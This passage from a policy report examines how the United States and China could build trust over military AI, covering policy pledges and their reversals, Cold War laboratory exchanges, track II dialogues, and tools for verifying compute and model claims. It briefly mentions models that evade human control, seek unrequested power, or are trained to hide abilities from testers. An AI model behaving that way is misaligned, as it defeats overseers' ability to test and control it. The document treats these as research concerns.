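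American plans suggest the same. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the use of AI and drones. This does not contradict the Shenzhen understanding, since people could still approve every operation. But a Chinese planner can watch the command acquire staff, money and aircraft, while his only evidence of the restraint is a television interview.

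### Developers' limits and their reversals

Companies have published more specific limits than governments have, and have also withdrawn several of them.

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise from its published principles in February 2025. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and gave up a commitment to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

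Anthropic's old commitment concerned safety rather than weapons, but the change to it shows how competition can weaken any limit. A pledge that applies only while a company is comfortably ahead stops applying when the race is closest, which is when a rival government would most want it to hold.

None of the three changes broke a law or needed anyone's permission. They were at least easy to see, because the companies had published the earlier wording and anyone could compare it with the new. A rival that relied on such a pledge would probably learn within days that it was gone, but would have had no warning.

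Anthropic then refused to give up a different limit, on military use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. The Department of Defense began to remove Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in defence work.

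The company sued, and two courts have reached different conclusions. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* recounts that in August Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable reason to think it would sabotage its model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in a separate case under a different rule. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security functions that the department considered authorised. The majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but held that the legal definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing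 that the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions.

The dispute makes Anthropic's limit more believable, because the company lost defence business rather than abandon it. It does much less to reassure Beijing about the United States. The department had also made awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI, so one company's refusal need not stop it from doing anything. A Chinese analyst could take the affair as proof that the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons, but the facts fit equally well with a department that, whatever its plans, will not let a supplier decide what soldiers may do. By Katsas's reasoning, a defence ministry could also treat respect for other states' sovereignty as a defect if it were written into a model's specification, which is a problem for anyone hoping to reassure foreigners that way.

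### What would strengthen a declaration

The two governments could improve the Shenzhen understanding a good deal without inspections. They could start by writing it down and choosing one of Bessent's three versions. They could also define a major operation, for example as any attack on the other's territory, ships or satellites, and say which rank of officer must approve it and whether approval covers one target or many. A precise rule would take away the excuse that the two sides had understood it differently, though it would not make cheating harder.

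A limit is also more useful if the rival can detect a breach from its own side. Washington cannot see whether a Chinese officer has approved a strike. But it might detect an AI agent inside its own nuclear command network, so a promise to keep such agents out of each other's networks would be easier to monitor than a promise about human involvement. Washington might still not know who had sent the agent, as happened at Hugging Face.

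Formal procedures can slow a state's withdrawal from a declared limit, and the prospect of punishment can discourage it. A state that wants to leave the Biological Weapons Convention must give three months' notice and explain its decision to the other members and the Security Council. The Shenzhen understanding has no such procedure, and a president could drop it without telling anyone. A public promise constrains a leader only if people at home or abroad punish a breach, and there is little evidence that they do.

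Domestic law can provide some of the punishment that a declared limit lacks. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability as the US military adopts AI. Frudd reports that Congress had not passed them. If it did, a future president who wanted to abandon the rule would have to seek a public vote in Congress or break the law with officials, contractors and judges as potential witnesses. In the Anthropic cases, American judges have sometimes ruled against the Pentagon on AI, although they did not on 25 September. A Chinese statute would reassure Washington less, because the Communist Party controls the courts that would enforce it.

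The treaty banning biological weapons did not stop the Soviet Union, which signed it months after approving an expansion of its weapons programme. The treaty became useful once evidence appeared. In 1989 the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain, and in March 1990 Britain and the United States formally asked Moscow to end the programme. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 when Western leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister about it. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, though Politburo papers prove that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992 and promised to close it, but he left the officials who had run it in place.

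## Do exchanges between laboratories reduce suspicion?

In September 1988 the Soviet government let American scientists measure the force of one of its nuclear explosions with a cable buried beside the bomb, while it was still hiding its biological weapons programme. Scientists who visit a rival's laboratories or test sites see how the other side works, and may build measuring tools with their hosts. They also get to know people they can later ask about an odd event. The risk is that they take home more than their hosts meant to share.

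### Measuring each other's bombs

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but by the late 1980s neither superpower had ratified it. Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan all held that remote readings could not show whether a Soviet test exceeded the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

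Distant instruments record how much an explosion shakes the ground, and the rock affects the result. Roughly, the magnitude *m* of the tremor depends on the yield *Y* in kilotons:

*m* = *a* + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

The number *a* is higher where the rock carries the waves with less loss. If, for example, *a* is 4.0 at one test site and 4.35 at another, a magnitude of 5.63 means 150 kilotons at the first site but only about 50 at the second. An analyst who used the wrong value could see cheating where there was none, or miss cheating that had occurred.

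To measure a bomb's yield, the Americans preferred CORRTEX, which needed an electrical cable within 10 or 15 yards of the blast (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed of the crushing gives the yield. But CORRTEX would have required the Soviet Union to let foreigners work next to its bombs, and the Soviets preferred seismic readings.

The two governments decided to try both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Specialists from the weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and the foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1988. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Both teams took measurements at each site. The Soviets invited the Americans to drill the hole at Semipalatinsk with their own rig, according to the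 Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. On the day of the second explosion, the Reagan administration said it believed the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The governments signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

The experiment tested only the instruments. It did not show that either side would respect the limit, since a government that planned to cheat later could still explode a permitted bomb in front of visitors. But it made possible an agreement under which cheating would be easier to catch.

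Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* also includes a recollection by Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet participant, that an American at Semipalatinsk said he could not imagine how the two countries could start a war now that he had got to know Soviet people. People who enjoyed the work may overrate what it did for their governments. The political thaw under Mikhail Gorbachev also came before the experiment, so the experiment was at least partly a result of better relations.

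### Sarov and Los Alamos

Hecker (2017), who directed the Los Alamos National Laboratory at the time, traces the next programme to those test sites. Americans had occasionally met Soviet weapons scientists at conferences, who hid their real employers by saying they belonged to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Over months of working together, the Americans learned which laboratories the Soviet scientists came from.

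In 1990 Mikhailov invited American scientists to Sarov, a closed city that did not appear on Soviet maps. Hecker sought approval in Washington but got little response until the second half of 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up. President George H. W. Bush had begun to worry that scientists leaving the Soviet nuclear complex would spread knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons. In February 1992 the directors of the two main Russian weapons laboratories visited Livermore and Los Alamos. Two weeks later Hecker and five colleagues landed in Sarov.

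At the second Russian laboratory, in Snezhinsk, the two sides drew up a list of joint work, including dismantling warheads more safely and keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists. Hecker heard that US National Security Council staff declared that the document did not exist and threw it away. The energy secretary approved cooperation only in basic science.

Roth's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (2016), a review of a two-volume history that Hecker edited, describes how a January 1993 agreement extended the work between American and Russian laboratories to guarding nuclear materials. Americans eventually helped to secure sites where the Russian navy stored warheads, though the navy at first admitted only a few of them and required them to keep the work secret even from their own colleagues. Los Alamos and its partner in Sarov also produced more than 400 research papers together.

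The programme almost certainly made Russian weapons and materials harder to steal, but its effect on suspicion between the governments is less clear. Hecker's history contains the testimony of more than 100 participants, who can describe their own friendships more reliably than what defence ministries believed. In 2014 the United States cut off cooperation on nuclear energy in response to the conflict in Ukraine, and Russia then cut off cooperation on nuclear security. A year later Hecker's Russian co-editors told him that, for political reasons, they could no longer publish a joint book with him.

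Russia's biological laboratories also received American and British visitors in that decade, but the visits ended in bargaining over access. The nuclear exchanges at Sarov probably went better because the scientists had nothing to deny. The American and Russian governments openly owned nuclear weapons, whereas the biologists had worked on a programme that broke a treaty. This difference weakens the support that the nuclear exchanges give to David Franz's view that the biological visits needed more talk about science.

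### The exchange with China

In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked for scientific contacts between the American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) is an insider's account by the manager of China programmes at Sandia, one of the three American laboratories. The American laboratories' main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Each side contributed its own work, no American money went to China, and officials from six US government bodies oversaw the contacts.

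The largest project was a demonstration near Beijing, planned for July 1998, of how to guard and account for nuclear material. The Chinese would supply the building, the material and the instruments for measuring it, and the Americans would supply the sensors, alarm displays and accounting software. The Americans had also held a workshop on export controls in August 1997, which 18 Chinese weapons scientists attended. The US embassy called it the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear industry.

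The Chinese did not accept every proposal. In 1996 the Americans suggested studying the tremors from mining in both countries, so that analysts would not mistake a quarry blast for a nuclear test. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, declined because the data might reveal the yields of past tests. Tremors from blasts of known size would help the Americans estimate *a* in the formula above for Chinese rock, and they could then re-estimate the yield from every old recording of a Chinese test. The refusal was therefore not evidence of a new weapons project.

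Host states have good reason to be cautious about laboratory exchanges. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) recounts that the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities. What they learned there about the geology and depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate Chinese yields more precisely.

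In May 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, accused China of stealing classified information on seven American warheads, including the W88, which arms submarine missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *China* summarises the charges. The committee also criticised the laboratory exchange, saying that visits let Chinese scientists meet American weapons scientists outside official sessions and made it easier to target the Americans for their secrets. It said the Chinese scientists had misled the Americans about their aims.

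Di Capua (1999), writing from Livermore in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, replied that everyone involved had recognised the risk from the beginning and taken steps to manage it, which the Cox committee did not discuss. The physicist Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, pointed out that the committee gave no evidence that laboratory visits or scientific exchanges had led to the loss of any classified information, and complained that it ignored what Americans had learned in China. He had visited the Chinese weapons academy twice and found his hosts, if anything, more forthcoming than Americans were with Chinese visitors.

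Both men were defending exchanges they had been involved in. But the committee objected to the visits because they provided an opportunity for spying, which is true of any visit. An earlier intelligence review, quoted in *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), had found it impossible to say how much China had gained from espionage as opposed to scientific contacts, publications, leaks and its own research.

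Accusations of espionage ended the exchange programme between US and Chinese nuclear laboratories. The FBI's espionage case against Wen Ho Lee, a former Los Alamos physicist, collapsed in 2000, but the exchange did not resume. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that Hui Zhang, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, was still calling for it to restart, beginning with less sensitive work.

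### Unofficial talks about AI

American and Chinese AI researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although Americans still write most of those papers without foreign partners. Academics in the two countries therefore already have many of the contacts that the nuclear scientists had to create, but people who build military AI have far fewer.

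Most organised discussion of AI risk between the United States and China happens in "track II" dialogues, unofficial talks among private citizens. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, including substantially helping anyone design weapons of mass destruction. At a later meeting in Venice, they proposed research on how to verify claims about AI systems. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run another dialogue, on AI and international security.

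These statements do not commit anyone in the Pentagon or the People's Liberation Army. They can still give officials wording that experts from both countries have accepted, which officials have found hard to agree on in their own talks. Scientists who spend three days arguing over a red line also learn who on the other side takes it seriously.

### Choosing safe topics

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, looked for subjects that Americans and Chinese could discuss without harming their own countries' security. They were concerned about proliferation, where a participant passes on knowledge that helps a rival build more dangerous systems, and about unintended disclosure of how capable a country's systems are.

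Proliferation is a problem because some safety methods also improve models. Developers use human feedback to make a model behave as they intend, for example, which makes it safer and also more useful to a general. Guest and Williams prefer methods that add little ability:

- keeping AI systems safe when they interact with each other;
- stopping systems from seeking power or resources nobody told them to seek;
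- detecting when a system behaves abnormally.

They also consider it fairly safe to compare regulations, testing rules and company safety policies, and to discuss dangers that published research already describes.

Unintended disclosure is harder to avoid. If an American mentions that a company has begun testing whether its models can help with biological weapons, Chinese participants may infer that the models have become capable enough to need testing. If several Chinese participants keep returning to cyberattacks, the Americans may conclude that a Chinese laboratory has seen something alarming. Either inference could be wrong, and participants may also hint at secret projects that sound more impressive than they are. Guest and Williams suggest that a debriefing might help participants notice such distortions.

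They advise sharing methods for testing whether a model can evade human control, but not methods for testing whether it can help with an attack. Testers often have to improve a model at a task to find out how dangerous it could be, so a good test of attacking ability also partly shows how to build that ability. By contrast, a rival would struggle to use a model's ability to escape its own operators as a weapon.

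Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of research by asking whether cooperation in each would advance AI generally, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm. The table's first two columns follow their analysis, and the last is an inference from what each kind of work covers.

| Area | Main difficulty | What it could tell a rival about weapons work |
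|---|---|---|
| Methods for verifying claims | May expose details of chips or data-centre security; a partner could hide a flaw in the tool | Nothing at first; a working method could later test a promise |
| Shared protocols, such as incident standards | Governments may push rules that favour their own firms | Which dangers the other side takes seriously |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software | A partner could misuse it or tamper with it | Only what happens on the shared machines |
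| Evaluation methods | Techniques for drawing out an ability can also improve it | Something about the models tested, if the partners test real ones |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification methods and protocols the least difficult to share, because verification usually confirms an existing claim and need not uncover anything new. They compared it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. To reduce the risk of hidden flaws, they suggested developing the tools in public and paying people who find faults. They reasoned from the nature of the research, without running a trial, and did not try to weigh the benefits.

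A state can also share a safety method with a rival. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and the United States benefited if Soviet weapons were less likely to go off by mistake. A method that reliably stopped AI systems from copying themselves without permission might be shared in the same way. But the Soviet Union could use the links and still plan an attack, so accepting such help is weak evidence of peaceful intentions.

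### Copying, access and companies

Accusations of copying have raised suspicion about AI exchanges, as the Cox Report did about nuclear ones. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, a technique called distillation. Distillation requires a large number of answers from the model, which an ordinary customer can buy, so cancelling scientific meetings would do little to prevent it. Meetings may suffer anyway, because a politician who believes that Chinese companies are stealing American technology is unlikely to welcome Chinese visitors to American laboratories. As in 1998, it would be hard to say how much of a Chinese model's quality came from copying, from open publications and from its developers' own ideas.

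Rules on access also limit what researchers can do together. Academics in many countries have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and joint work against lists of controlled technology. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. A Chinese scientist might therefore be welcome at a conference on AI safety but unable to work with the model under discussion. By contrast, when US and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests together in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk in 1988, both teams could use their own instruments.

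The nuclear laboratories belonged to governments or worked for them, so officials on both sides could, and did, pay for visits, decide who went and forbid projects. Private companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier models, and what an employee reveals at a workshop may be very valuable to a domestic competitor as well as to a foreign state. Guest and Williams note that developers might keep staff away for this reason. Companies also have reasons to cooperate that governments lack, such as making products that work together in several markets, but these are reasons to agree on common standards rather than to talk frankly about military customers.

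### Does safe research say anything about weapons?

Exchanges between laboratories mostly don't reduce suspicion, because topics count as safe partly because they avoid sensitive military matters. A hostile state could share its best work on detecting abnormal behaviour in AI and give up nothing it needed for an attack. It might even gain, since an army also wants systems that behave predictably. Guest and Williams acknowledge that clarifying what governments intend to do with AI could build trust, but they put this among the riskier subjects because it might reveal a country's strategy and abilities. A cautious organiser would therefore leave out the subject that bears most directly on reassurance.

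Contacts made through safe research can still be useful when something odd happens. If an American company suddenly tightened its security and stopped publishing on a subject, analysts in Beijing might suspect a military breakthrough. A Chinese researcher who knows someone at the company could ask, and might hear that a thief had tried to steal its model weights. The answer is more credible from a person with a reputation to protect, but it is not proof. Soviet weapons scientists lied to foreigners about where they worked, and even an honest contact can be misinformed. The KGB told scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme that the Americans were still making biological weapons, and some presumably believed it.

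Research on verification is the best candidate for an exception, because a hostile state would lose if the resulting tools exposed its programme. It could still join to learn, slow the work down or plant a flaw, then leave before anyone used the tools. Joining is therefore weak evidence of good intentions. Agreeing to let a rival use the finished tools on one's own systems would be much stronger evidence.

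What an exchange reveals also depends on who takes part. The nuclear exchanges carried some information about weapons because weapons scientists took part in them. Brundage cites the Joint Verification Experiment as an inspiration for public trials of ways to show that AI is benign. He would start with commercial systems and thinks that armed forces may eventually test one another's AI, once there are stronger foundations for it. A trial between two companies could establish that a method works, but a government that fears the other side's armed forces would learn little about them from it.

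The scientists of 1988 also had a precise dispute to settle about whether a blast had exceeded 150 kilotons. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI. Until they do, their scientists can build instruments together but will have no agreed limit to check with them.

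## Can AI claims be checked without giving away secrets?

Researchers have designed many tools for checking claims about AI, although governments have not yet agreed on a limit to check. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, an ideal scheme would show one party that another was following agreed rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. This would remove the trade-off between transparency and security that makes states refuse inspectors. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could do this for both states and companies. Most of the tools are still designs or prototypes.

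### What a rival would have to check

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors would have to confirm both that a state's declared computing was what the state said it was and that the state had no undeclared computing. For state A and its rival, B, the four claims would require the following checks.

| Claim | What B would have to check | Possible tools |
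|---|---|---|
| Capability | That the test was sound, and that A runs the model it tested | Secure testing; digital fingerprints of models |
| Use | What A's known chips are doing | Records of each chip's work; re-running samples of it |
| Completeness | That A has no unlisted chips, data centres or models | Tracking chips from the factory; satellites; informants |
| Permanence | That A cannot change course without B noticing in time | Continuous monitoring; chips that enforce rules |

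In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. They expect checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain "limited" even then. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think most methods need years of research, though letting inspectors into data centres could often make up for missing technology.

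### Counting chips and finding data centres

Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech way to count chips that could be used immediately. A declares its chips, and inspectors visit the data centres, count them and install cameras to make sure no chips are removed. A has to reveal the location and size of its data centres, and the inspectors may see other things too.

B could also check a chip's location remotely. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. B learns roughly where the chip is but nothing about its work. But if A extracted the key, it could leave a device with that key at the declared address and move the chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection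 against tampering before B could rely on this.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, write that only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all of the chips, and three firms make the fast memory they need. For chips already sold, they report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI located only 15% of the total in specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

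B can also search for data centres with satellites, without A's permission. The table shows how this gets harder as sites get smaller, with size measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The last column gives the time a site would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, assuming that each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft US-Chinese treaty that would ban training above that number of operations.

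| Chips | Power | What an observer could see from outside | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, odd on so small a building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning | 9 to 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 chips are mostly detectable and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They rely on a single open study, in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state trying to hide might conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

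The draft treaty would ban groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025 and, at the speed assumed in the table, would need about five years to reach the training limit. But inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on sales records and informants to find every group of 17 chips in a large country.

### Confirming what known chips are doing

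Inspectors could do what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting at data centres that A has declared. Suppose A has 10,000 chips at one site, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If A can prove that it used 6.9 million of these to train a drug-discovery model and answer hospitals' questions, only 0.3 million are left. A banned training run that needed 1 million chip-hours could not have taken place there in those 30 days.

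To prove that the training happened as declared, A saves snapshots of the model along the way, together with the data and code used between them. B picks some snapshots at random, repeats the training from each one to the next, and compares the results. If A had invented 2% of these stretches of training, B would have a 98% chance of finding a false one by repeating 200 of them. The repetition uses A's weights and data, so it has to take place on computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

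Repeating declared work shows that the work was real, but A could still exaggerate how many chip-hours it took and use the extra hours for something else. B therefore needs an independent measure of how hard the chips worked. A's software can't alter a power meter's reading, but A can vary how much energy each operation takes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, found that power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly, and that repeating the declared work as well tightens the limit. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) looks at the current supplied to the chips instead.

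Other methods also try to avoid exposing the work itself. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) discusses a proposal to send puzzles to random chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, without requiring a processor that both sides trust. The recordings provide raw evidence for later checks, but the method does not deal with undeclared chips.

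A simpler option is to limit how fast groups of chips can communicate. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates, which can be as large as the model itself, while chips that answer users send out only text. Suppose A connects 128 chips to the outside world through a link that carries one gigabit a second. A one-terabyte update would take more than two hours to send, but the link could carry text for many thousands of users. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The limit would let A use its models but make training a large new one slow.

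### Testing a model without seeing it

To show that it runs the model it tested, a state can publish a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the model's weights. Changing one weight changes the string, but nobody can work out the weights from it. Each chip that runs the model can then calculate and report the hash.

Companies already sell services that come close to checking AI claims without giving away secrets. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even its owner cannot look into. Microsoft publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved, and outsiders can confirm them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies similar methods to further training. Its system records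 hashes during training and lets a client have small parts of the work repeated in a sealed environment.

The hash changes whenever A trains the model a little more, even for a harmless reason, so A would have to repeat the test or prove what the extra training was. The method also covers only chips that take part, so it would miss a copy of the weights on a closed military network.

Two governments could run the test itself in a sealed environment. Suppose B wants to test whether A's model can help make a nerve agent, but doesn't want A to see the questions. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both states would build, secure and inspect. A would send its model's weights and B would send its questions and marking software, all encrypted. Both would review the code beforehand, the hash would confirm that A had sent the right model, and only a score would come out.

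B's software could not leak A's model weights through a whole-number score from 0 to 100, because the score carries less than seven bits of information and a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion. B might still use the score to steal a small secret, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question about a weapon.

A test that reveals so little is also weaker. A low score may mean only that testers have not brought out the model's full ability, and testers who saw just the score would struggle to do better. They also couldn't tell whether a model lacks an ability or has been trained by its developer to hide it, which Harack and colleagues list as an open problem.

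Some leading chips already have sealed environments, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a judgement that sealed environments cannot yet verify a workload in detail without showing the verifier the customer's code or data. The neutral data centre is further off, since Harack and colleagues still call for a roadmap towards one.

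### Chips that enforce promises

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would add a second processor to an AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anybody tampers with it. This processor could report what the chip had done or stop it from breaking a rule. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Part III of their study of these devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider two kinds of agreement. In one, the chips only provide evidence that their owner has complied. In the other, they enforce shared rules, which the parties can update if designated approvers agree.

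B would have to trust a device that might contain a hidden flaw. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could design it together, or that each could build its own version of the added processor, with the device containing both and locking if their outputs didn't match. They also suggest taking apart and testing about one finished device in a thousand. If A had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. However, they note that a thief might need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model, and the sample would have only a 0.1% chance of including that device.

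Aarne and Petrie think these devices could help keep nuclear-armed rivals from feeling threatened, through what they call balance-of-power guarantees and sovereignty guarantees. A guarantee not to undermine another state's nuclear deterrent would also help, by addressing some Chinese researchers' fear that American AI could help find and destroy China's missiles.

Hardware that runs only models both governments have approved might support such a guarantee, if those models refuse to help find missiles. Scher and Thiergart think that with a few years of research, developers could probably make current models refuse to violate international agreements, but that doing the same with future models may be extremely difficult.

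Finding a missile launcher in satellite images is much the same task as finding any other large lorry, so a chip could confirm which model it was running but not why someone wanted to find the lorry. The air force would also have to install the devices in its targeting computers, and Harack and colleagues expect military systems of that sort to stay hard to check.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of a FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that monitoring devices outside the chip might need only months of focused work, while new features inside chips would take several years to spread. Those estimates assumed serious effort, so they are probably best read as the time a government would need after deciding to pay for the work. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*,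 writes that monitoring methods still need to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

### People who know

Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and spying as ways of using human sources. They consider whistleblower programmes ready to use because these need no new technology, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know a secret and how loyal they are.

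Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, has proposed worldwide rewards for informants, which would matter most for small secret projects. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 500 people know, someone will almost certainly report it, but if only 20 know, the chance is 18%. If a reward raised each person's chance to 5%, the chance with 20 people would be 64%. Informants could therefore help find sites that are too small for satellites to detect.

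The Soviet biological weapons programme is a warning against relying on such numbers. The programme was large, but the laboratory director whose defection led to British and American protests came forward only about 18 years after Moscow approved its expansion. A state can choose loyal staff, watch them, and punish them or their families. A reward for coming forward would have to make up for losing a career and perhaps a country, and it would be worth little without a safe way out.

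Rewards would also attract false reports, and inspectors in Iraq never found the mobile germ-weapons labs that governments had told them about. A fund could pay only after inspectors had confirmed a report, but informants would then have to take the risk before being paid. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping reports non-public and limiting what staff may report, which would protect commercial secrets. But Beijing and Washington would probably each treat a foreign fund that paid their own country's engineers as espionage. A joint fund with the same rules for both countries might be easier to accept.

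### Where checking stops

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work lists three useful things to know: where AI chips are, how people use them, and what the AIs trained on them can do. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. If B knew all of this about A's declared data centres, it would know how many chips A had, when A had trained a new model, and which model was answering questions. It still wouldn't know whether a chemist who used that model was discarding toxic molecules or keeping them.

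To find out, B would have to know what people asked. Software in a sealed environment could scan the questions and report only how many looked like weapons work. But suppose A's chemists ask 10 million questions a month, 100 of which are for a weapon. If the software catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one innocent question in a thousand, it will report about 10,090 suspicious questions, fewer than 1% of them about a weapon. B would want to read the flagged questions, and A would refuse because they would include its drug companies' research.

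The secure methods work best for questions with a definite answer, such as whether two models are identical or how many operations a training run took. They are less suited to establishing the purpose of ordinary use. Barnett also expects that some states will not let anyone track the chips in their military data centres. In that case, B could verify that A's civilian computing was civilian but learn nothing about the military computing that worried it.

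### How fast the checks wear out

Many of these checks rely on a dangerous model needing a lot of chips to train. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability by between 3 and 60 times a year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, it would take about 1,100 in two years at the slow rate and three at the fast one. Within a year, even the slow rate would make such a project too small for satellites to find reliably. The range is very wide, and Barnett works at MIRI, which has an interest in showing that time is short, but his argument does not depend on the fast rate.

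Distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites, has a similar effect because each site can be small. Barnett notes that both leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish more efficient methods. Methods that need fewer exchanges between sites would also weaken the limit on communication speed. Harack and colleagues thought that checks on data centres were possible even assuming that distributed training would work well and algorithms would improve quickly, but their scheme would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

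Limits on training no longer help once a model exists, so checks on training are most useful before anybody has built the model that a rival fears. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A state also cannot prove that it has deleted a model, because training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in saved snapshots.

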